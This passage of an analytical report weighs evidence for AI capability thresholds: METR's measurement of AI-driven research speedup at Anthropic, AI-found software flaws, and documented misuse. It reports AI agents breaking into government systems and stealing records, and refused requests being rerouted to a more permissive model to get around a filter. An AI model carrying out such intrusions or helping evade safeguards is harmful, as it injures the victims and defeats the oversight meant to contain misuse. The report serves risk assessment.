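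These limits apply only if each test matches the conditions of the real project, and separate tests often make a stage easier. Active Site gave its participants the DNA they needed for virus production, but in a continuous project they would have had to use their own. Suppose someone completes one stage 80% of the time, but half of those successes yield poor material. The next stage works 70% of the time with good material and 35% with poor material. If testers supply good material for the second stage, multiplying the two results gives 56%, but the true success rate for both stages is 42%.

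Testing stages separately can also miss problems in connecting them. AISI found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a design but struggled to complete it, partly because they put the sequences in the wrong order.

People who are good at one stage tend to be good at others, so multiplying the success rates for each stage can also make a project look harder than it is, as it did for Active Site's novices. A test that allows only one attempt per stage leaves out the benefit of retrying, although people can retry a stage only if they notice that it failed and have enough materials left.

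Testers can measure the overall success rate correctly and still misjudge which stage is the obstacle. When Rodriguez and colleagues corrected Active Site's cloning results, the success rate among AI users who requested materials stayed at 20%. But if a better model gave all of these users a workable plan, their success rate would rise only to 21% based on the original figures, whereas it could double to about 41% based on the corrected ones.

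## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research as a speed, which provides a unit for measuring excess that its biology thresholds lack. AI reaches the threshold if it doubles the rate at which AI systems improve, so AI that tripled the rate would be at one and a half times the threshold. The worry is that faster research could suddenly produce extreme abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards.

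### What has to double

In early February 2026, Anthropic still used its older threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. The policy that took effect later that month referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not doubling researchers' productivity. Its summary of the next two revisions, in April and May, lists no change to this definition.

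The distinction matters because research also needs computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the total research labour of humans and AIs, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C stays the same, doubling L makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress requires about 3.5 times as much L. The exponents are assumptions, but whenever experiments are a separate bottleneck, progress will speed up by a smaller factor than L grows.

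### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

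The main publishable measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For example, an increase from 10 points a year to 19 points a year would be a 1.9-fold acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the range METR found when it analysed the benchmarks in other ways.

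| Data or method | Rate since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including new unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's early models may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

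The result also depends on the comparison period. The policy's February wording used 2018 to 2024, but METR's comparison starts in March 2024. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make doubling it a smaller achievement. AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

### Separating AI's contribution

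Faster progress crosses the threshold only if AI causes it, and progress can also speed up because researchers find a better method. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of its four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. That change in method would have sped up progress even if humans had done all the research.

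METR checked whether Anthropic's training compute had started to grow faster, and was confident that this did not explain the acceleration. It also had data on headcount and on which staff made which advances, and it asked researchers how they used AI. It estimated that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It was a judgment based on all the evidence, because no comparable group of Anthropic researchers was working without AI.

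If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8, just short of the threshold.

Tadepalli thinks AI's share is smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also need computing power for experiments, and Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add more for that purpose as AI made its researchers more productive. If labour (L) and computing power (C) both doubled, the rate of progress would double too, but the extra labour alone would have raised it only 1.46-fold, which is 46% of the increase. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below half. One could reply that the extra computing power was worth buying only because AI gave researchers more ideas to test, so AI deserves some of the credit for it. Anthropic's April clarification does not cover this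 case.

Readers can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR arrived at 80%. They also can't check why METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, a conclusion it was not confident in.

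Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment and independence. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

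### A test of research judgment

Testers could also directly measure one part of research, deciding which experiments to run. They could give a model and a group of human experts the same open-ended research tasks and have the same coding agent run everyone's experiments, so that the results depend more on the choice of experiments than on programming skill.

The score could be the progress made with a given amount of computing power. Unlike a percentage, this score can keep rising after a model has overtaken the experts.

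But an AI model that proved twice as efficient as the experts would speed up progress by only about 37%, according to Tadepalli's model, in which making every experiment twice as efficient is equivalent to doubling the computing power. Even that estimate could be too high, because a company's own researchers may choose experiments better than the recruited experts, and a handful of tasks can't represent all of a company's research. An AI model well below the threshold could therefore do very well on such a test.

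### Asking the staff

An easier method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic relied on this in February 2026, when it surveyed 16 of its staff about Opus 4.6. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate that research. METR's November findings support this objection. It found that progress was about twice as fast even though AI still could not make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

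In other surveys, employees estimated how much AI increased their output. In March 2026, the median estimate from 130 Anthropic employees was fourfold with Mythos Preview, as The Decoder reports, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, the average estimate from staff using the best internal model was about 12-fold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In Tadepalli's model, with no extra computing power, a fourfold gain would make progress 2.1 times as fast and a 12-fold gain would make it 3.9 times as fast, which is far above METR's estimate. METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, since they came from quick Slack polls, and one person's gain may not speed up the whole company.

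People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. AI increased their working time by 19%, but they believed it had cut that time by 20%.

The tools have improved a lot since then, and trials like this have become harder to run. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that a follow-up study was missing many of the tasks and developers likely to benefit most, mainly because people now expected so much from AI. Lower pay may also have deterred some developers. METR concluded that its new estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound. Trials may therefore understate AI's effect, while surveys may exaggerate it.

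Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR measured value. METR suspected that even these estimates were too high.

Company records avoid the problem of self-report but need just as much interpretation. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) analyzed what the eightfold rise could mean. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, with extra code worth little because other work had become the bottleneck, or only moderately faster, with extra code still valuable. METR inferred that researchers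 had become more than twice as productive. In Tadepalli's model, a doubling of productivity would still fall short of the threshold.

### From August to November

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

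METR was right about this, because none of these methods can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and reporting only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on hid how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

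On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold. In the previous version, it had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based the new position on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the amendment, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

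Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card assesses one model while the filing is a forecast about the company's research as a whole. Any threshold based on a rate of progress has this difficulty, because a company's rate depends on its staff, its computing power and all the models it uses. The same model could therefore push one company past the threshold but not another.

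Some outsiders thought Anthropic had been too cautious. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### What a test could have ruled in

To rule in a doubling, a test would need a lower bound above 2. METR's interval for the benchmark trend starts at 1.5, so the trend is good evidence that progress on these tasks sped up but can't confirm that it doubled. If the relative uncertainty stayed the same, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 for the whole interval to be above 2. If AI caused only 80% of the increase, the total rate would have to rise 2.25-fold for AI alone to account for a doubling, and the estimate would have to be about 2.9.

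The measurement is also slow, because evaluators need several models to estimate a rate. Even with a year of data since October 2025, METR's interval for the speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8. By its central estimate, Anthropic had made roughly two years of ordinary progress in that time. In August, the available evidence was not enough to rule a doubling in or out. Waiting for proof would have meant letting the faster research continue, so it made sense for Anthropic to act on a forecast. But a forecast based on largely secret evidence is not a rule-in result, and another company or a government could reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

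A company could get earlier and clearer evidence by randomly withholding its newest model from some research teams for a few months and comparing their progress with that of the others. If each team's staff and computing power stayed the same, the comparison would isolate AI's effect. However, the company would lose some of the progress the model makes possible. Teams also share code and ideas, so those without the model would still benefit from it indirectly, and the comparison would underestimate its effect. Researchers might also refuse to take part, as some of METR's developers did when much less was at stake.

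## Real-world misuse and discoveries

Evidence of a dangerous capability can also come from events that nobody set up as a test. If an AI system finds a flaw in software that experts have checked for decades, or helps someone break into a government network, a critic can't object that the task was unrealistic, because the defences and the users are real. But nobody controls the conditions, so it is often hard to tell what the AI did, what people did, and whether the same thing would have happened without AI.

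These events include useful discoveries that require a hazardous skill, misuse that a developer detects, and attacks that have already succeeded.

### Unknown flaws in real software

A flaw that a program's developers don't know about is valuable to an attacker because nobody has fixed it. Finding one is just as useful to a defender, so researchers can do some good by testing this hazardous skill on real software.

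Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic turned to real software because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated its benchmarks. Searching for unreported flaws also rules out memorised answers, because the model can't have learned about those flaws in training. People chose the software, set up isolated copies and checked the results, but the model usually searched without help after one short request.

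One of its finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for just under $20,000, and these also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40 findings in all, the average cost was about $500 each, ten times the cost of the run that found the 27-year-old flaw.

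Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

People had missed the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, so they probably wouldn't have found it soon without AI. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because nobody paid a team of human experts the same amount to search the same code. Firefox offers a better comparison, between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on a scheme that gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two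 versions earlier with Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Other AI systems had already found previously unknown flaws. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional committee that Berkeley researchers had found 15 in 2025 and that a Google system had found roughly 20 that summer. He argued that the newest models continued a trend and should not have surprised anyone. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and Google.

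Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

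The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed. The rate for all 37,966 candidates could be lower, because the programme gives priority to flaws that look serious. Anthropic also counts a flaw as valid if someone else had already reported it, or if the people who maintain the software don't plan to fix it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check.

Critics have found problems with the figures. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and software maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws at the time, but the ledger behind it listed 202. For curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the count of reported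 flaws fell from five to one. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed yet and that Anthropic was simply asking people to trust it.

Anthropic withholds the details of its findings because attackers could use them before a fix is ready. In the meantime, it publishes digital fingerprints of thousands of findings so that outsiders can later confirm it hasn't changed its account.

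These disputes cast doubt on how many serious flaws the models have found, but not on whether they can find them. Maintainers would hardly have written 629 fixes for flaws that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who is outside the company and leads the development of curl, had complained for years about worthless AI-written reports. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he says these gave way to "high quality chaos" in about March 2026.

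It is less clear how close this comes to OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns well-protected real systems. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but the model worked on isolated copies of the software, often with access to the source code. Their results are strong evidence that it can find and exploit flaws, but weaker evidence that it could do so against a live network with people defending it.

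### Misuse that a developer detected

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. People chose the targets and decided when to attack and which data to take. They also had to check Claude's findings, which were exaggerated and sometimes made up.

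The 80–90% figure measures AI's share of the effort, but humans made the most important decisions. A well-funded spy agency could probably have attacked some of these organisations without AI, especially since the operation relied mostly on existing open-source tools. AI may have mattered most by letting a few people attack many targets at once, but there was no comparable operation without AI to measure this against.

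Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic named no victims and could see only how the group used Anthropic's model, so outsiders could check little of its account.

Anthropic's next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. For one previously undocumented flaw, the activist used Claude to develop an attack that worked on at least four websites. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is the company's judgment,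 but one person breaking into that many organisations is consistent with a large uplift.

The five biology cases in the same collection are harder to interpret, and some of the coverage overstated them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic describes working scientists whose research could serve either medicine or weapons, and writes that "we do not assert that they intended harm". It also says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude.

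Anthropic did not block all of the requests. Its filter stopped a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. In a second case, a scientist planning bird flu experiments could get help only from the company's weakest models, and Anthropic thinks this help was mainly clerical. The other three projects went ahead largely unhindered. For one of them, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Even a blocked request may get an answer elsewhere, because the platform in the first case began sending refused requests to a more permissive rival model.

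These cases are weak evidence of capability. A virologist with access to a specialised laboratory can write a grant application without AI, so the model may have done little more than save time. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and techniques, which protects the scientists but prevents anyone from checking its interpretation of their work. The cases are better evidence of demand, because they suggest that scientists in sensitive fields want these models enough to get around the company's restrictions, which no capability test could have revealed.

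### Attacks on public bodies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) attributes the findings to Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker combined manual work with AI, breached at least nine public bodies and stole 195 million records.

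Expert Insights attributes the breach to one hacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) attributes it to a small group. Barrientos, in *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies*, writes that the breach exposed the data of 195 million citizens, but Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of the records must concern people already counted. Barrientos also reports that Claude executed 75% of the attack commands. As with the espionage campaign, that figure doesn't show how much of the attack would have been possible without Claude.

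Several reports of an event may all rely on one investigation. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, includes an AI-generated summary but no independent confirmation. The developer's response is more useful evidence. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* relays a report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic had its own records and no obvious reason to admit to a breach that hadn't happened, so Claude's involvement seems well established.

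In July 2026, AI agents spent about four days attacking Taiwanese government systems. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reports that they compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, an Israeli security company, discovered the attack, and SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed it.

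The ministry confirmed an AI-assisted attack, which is less than the headlines claimed. An executive interviewed by SC Media preferred the term "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets, set the goals and assembled the software. An expert at the security company Kaspersky similarly told Inc. Russia that the published data show a high degree of automation but don't rule out human involvement at some stage. Inc. Russia adds that Dream gave no evidence that the agents broke into the nuclear safety agency or the energy companies they also targeted. Dream thought it highly probable that the operator was connected to China, mainly because of the language of internal messages, but did not attribute the attack to a group or country.

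The agents relied on familiar weaknesses. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026), an expert from the security company Black Duck says the agents "invented nothing new". A skilled human team could therefore have carried out the same attack, probably more slowly. Investigators couldn't identify the model behind the agents. The attack may show what some AI system can do, but developers can't use it to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

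Reports often describe such attacks as the first of their kind. Anthropic described its 2025 case as the first documented attack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. Dream's researchers called the Taiwanese case the first end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. In September, seven months after the news from Mexico, Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026) reported the Australian prime minister's statement that an OpenAI agent had hacked a national healthcare database. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported another first in November. These claims can all be true only if each uses a different definition of autonomy, and a capability threshold that mentions "without human help" would need a single definition.

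More independent sources are beginning to confirm attacks by AI agents. *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Switzerland's cyber security agency confirmed five such attacks in November, three of them on operators of critical infrastructure. A national agency can speak to the victims directly and, unlike Gambit or Dream, has no security products to sell.

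### How much one success proves

As with the simulated networks, one confirmed success shows that a system can do something, but not how often it would succeed. Suppose an AI agent has broken into one well-defended company, and nobody knows how many other companies people tried to attack with it. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the true success rate, calculated as before.

| Attempts behind the one success | Lower bound | Upper bound |
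|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None |
| 10 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 0.05% |

The lower bound on the success rate is always above zero, so a single success proves that the capability exists. But the plausible rate could be anything from almost certain success to less than one in 100,000, depending on how many attempts were made, which investigators rarely know.

The activist succeeded against 14 of 42 targets, a rate of one in three, but Anthropic says that its published cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable ones. If 99 other people had each tried 42 targets and failed every time, the rate for the whole group would be 14 in 4,200, or 0.3%. This selection makes success rates from the published cases unreliable for estimating how far a system exceeds the threshold, although a rule-in argument that needs only one success can still hold.

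Known cases are also limited to attacks that someone detected. Dream learned of the Taiwanese attack from an archive left open on the internet. Playtech's *Un agent AI a atacat singur rețeaua unui minister* describes an operation against Thailand's finance ministry in the same month. Researchers discovered it because the attackers had left three folders unprotected. Google likewise found that the tools in its November case left conspicuous traces. The public record may therefore contain mostly careless attackers, and more careful ones may be getting better results.

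The organisations that publish these accounts also have something to gain. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. An AI developer can use a misuse report to show that its models are powerful and its monitoring works. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue that only verified users should get the most advanced biological help. A developer could also withhold an embarrassing case, so published accounts could either overstate or understate misuse.

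Above all, this evidence comes late. Gambit published its first findings about two months after the Mexican attacks began, when the attackers had already taken the data. The evidence also tends to concern older models. In its September cases, Anthropic found only one misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The incidents give only a lower bound on what the strongest models could do without safeguards, because they show what determined people could get from weaker models with safeguards in place.

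### What the lack of a biological attack proves

AI-driven cyberattacks are now common enough for national agencies to count them, but there appears to be no public case of a biological attack that depended on AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports only that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen. This does not rule out that a person has had useful help from AI without anyone noticing.

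The lack of cases is reassuring only if we would probably have seen some by now had AI made such attacks feasible. The expected number of public cases in a year is the number of people who try with AI, multiplied by the share whom safeguards fail to stop, the share of those who succeed, and the share of successes that become public as AI-enabled attacks. If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. The figures below are invented and describe a scenario in which AI does make attacks feasible in both fields.

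| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| People who try with AI each year | 20 | 10,000 |
| Share whom safeguards fail to stop | 20% | 50% |
| Success rate of the rest | 5% | 5% |
| Share of successes that become public | 50% | 10% |
| Expected public cases a year | 0.1 | 25 |
| Chance of a year with none | 90% | Almost zero |

With these numbers, a year without a public cyberattack would be overwhelming evidence that AI could not make such attacks feasible. A year without a public biological attack would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which would lower a 30% estimate that AI could make such attacks feasible to only 28%. Reaching a ratio of 0.1, the usual standard for strong evidence of absence, would take 23 years without one, and the models would have changed completely long before then.

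The biological figures are all low because very few people are likely to try, an outbreak may look natural, and even if investigators catch the attacker, they may never learn that AI helped. Failed attempts leave even less of a record. Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says nobody knows how many biological plots failed, were stopped, or were abandoned because they proved too difficult. He is quoted by Enikos, a Greek news site, in its summary of a *New York Times* analysis.

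Safeguards reduce the danger, but they also make an absence of attacks weaker evidence about what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If no attack follows, that might be because the model couldn't have helped or because the safeguards prevented it from helping. In the table, removing every safeguard would raise the expected number of biological cases from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, and even then there would be a 61% chance of a year with no cases.

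The Stanford biologist Drew Endy, whom Enikos also quotes, considers the net effect of models like Claude on today's biosecurity risk relatively limited. He may well be right, but the lack of attacks is only weak evidence for his view. The trials in earlier sections are better evidence, because researchers know how many people tried and how many failed.

Developers could make the real-world record more informative by publishing counts of attempts as well as striking cases. In an early example, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If several companies regularly published such counts, using a shared definition of what is concerning, observers might see a rise in serious attempts before any of them succeeded.

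## What rule-in tests cost and the hazards they create

Evidence from real attacks comes only after someone has done harm. Planned tests can provide evidence earlier, but they require money, staff and safety precautions, and money is probably not the main obstacle.

### Trials, question sets and ranges

| Test | Cost to create | Time and people | Cost of testing another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | $1.9 million | Four people for more than a year | New participants for eight weeks |
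| Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million | – | Very little |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | – | Very little |
| Zero Energy cyber range | – | Five months | $168 to $429 per run |

Righetti's essay for METR gives the costs of the first three tests. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, and LAB-Bench is FutureHouse's set of biology questions. A trial in which 153 people spent eight weeks in a laboratory cost less than one of these question sets.

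Righetti argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can run a complicated operation well. Before the trial began, the team had to invent and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the participants. A repeat should be quicker, but its staff would have to work out how to teach novices to use new models, and they would have to search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice. That search can take a long time, and Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the conversations more than 14 months after the trial ended.

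He also argues that a benchmark is more expensive than it looks if models beat it within months. Developers used these tests mainly to show that models did worse than experts. Once models do better, the test is no longer reassuring, and someone has to pay for a harder one. If each $0.4 million test is useful for only three months, a year of such tests costs $1.6 million, nearly as much as the trial.

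Trial results also go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings described failures that newer models no longer show. Active Site's main result, that AI gave novices no significant help, could expire in the same way. Its estimate of what novices can do with only the internet should last longer, because it doesn't depend on the models.

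The cost of a trial also depends on how small an effect it has to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as fivefold uplift. With Active Site's control rate of 6.6%, the earlier formula gives about 44 people per group for a fivefold effect, but about 440 for a doubling. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant, and at that rate the larger trial would cost almost $11 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed.

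The gold-standard trial that Righetti proposed in 2024 would cost much more. Giving each of the 150 participants a $50,000 budget would cost $7.5 million, before any spending on laboratories, staff or prizes.

Cyber ranges are slow to build but cheap to rerun. Ghanem suggests that few suitable ranges existed because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks. Most existing ranges were designed to train people or test older kinds of AI. AISI therefore builds its own from virtual machines on powerful servers, which lets it mix operating systems and control which machines can reach each other.

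*AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. A much higher estimate, $12,500 for each Mythos Preview attempt, also circulated. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley) explains that this estimate was calculated by charging all 100 million tokens at the model's output price, which is five times its input price.

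Low costs make it practical to retest a model whenever it changes. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on both of its early ranges about a month after the first test. Shah (2026) notes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model had improved without a new release. A laboratory trial would not have detected this, because its participants would still have been using the first version.

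Reruns can become expensive if testers want to find the most a model can do. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling adds 5 points, raising the rate from 20% to 60% takes eight doublings, or 256 times the budget, so a $10 run would cost $2,560.

### Results that arrive late

Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, during which Righetti counted four frontier model launches. Hong and colleagues published its results in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. If AI's skill in biology grew as fast as the cyber time horizons AISI measures, it would have roughly tripled in that time.

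A late result is still useful if the developer can act on it. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after release. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, provided misuse is unlikely.

A company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 11 days later. Testers can run automated tests in that time, but not an eight-week trial. A joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's cyber skills were significantly below those of the best recent models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

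Trials of closed models could give some warning about the open-weight models that follow them. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. If the lag in biology is similar, researchers would have to produce a result within that time, and Active Site took longer. A developer could hold back the weights until a trial was complete, but that would delay their release by months.

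### Regular and continuous trials

Righetti suggests running a trial about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. Suppose each trial lasts two months and the analysis takes another month. A model released at a random time would wait three months on average for the next trial, so its result would arrive about six months after release on average and nine months at worst.

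If publication took six months from the last session, as it did for Active Site, the average delay would be 11 months. Faster analysis would shorten that delay more than running trials more often. Cutting the analysis from six months to one would save five months, while running a trial every three months instead of every six would save an average of a month and a half. Researchers could also give developers the main result before the full paper is ready.

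Righetti acknowledges that this schedule fails if a release is irreversible, if the danger between trials is intolerable, or if the next trial is too far away. It would also work poorly if a model's capabilities jumped suddenly just after a trial began.

For a period when decision-makers need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants and observe how they do as new models come out. The team would stay together and the laboratory would already be running, but each model would have few users. If the trial recruited 300 people a year and gave half of them AI, and a new model arrived every two months, each model would have only 25 users, about a third of the number needed to detect even a tripling. At Active Site's completion rates, one or two of them would finish the core sequence.

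Researchers could use the same control group for every model, as long as people recruited in different months were similar. They would notice if half the users suddenly began to succeed, but could easily miss a smaller change. Even the first complete results for a new model would take eight weeks, which is too long for Kimi K3's schedule.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

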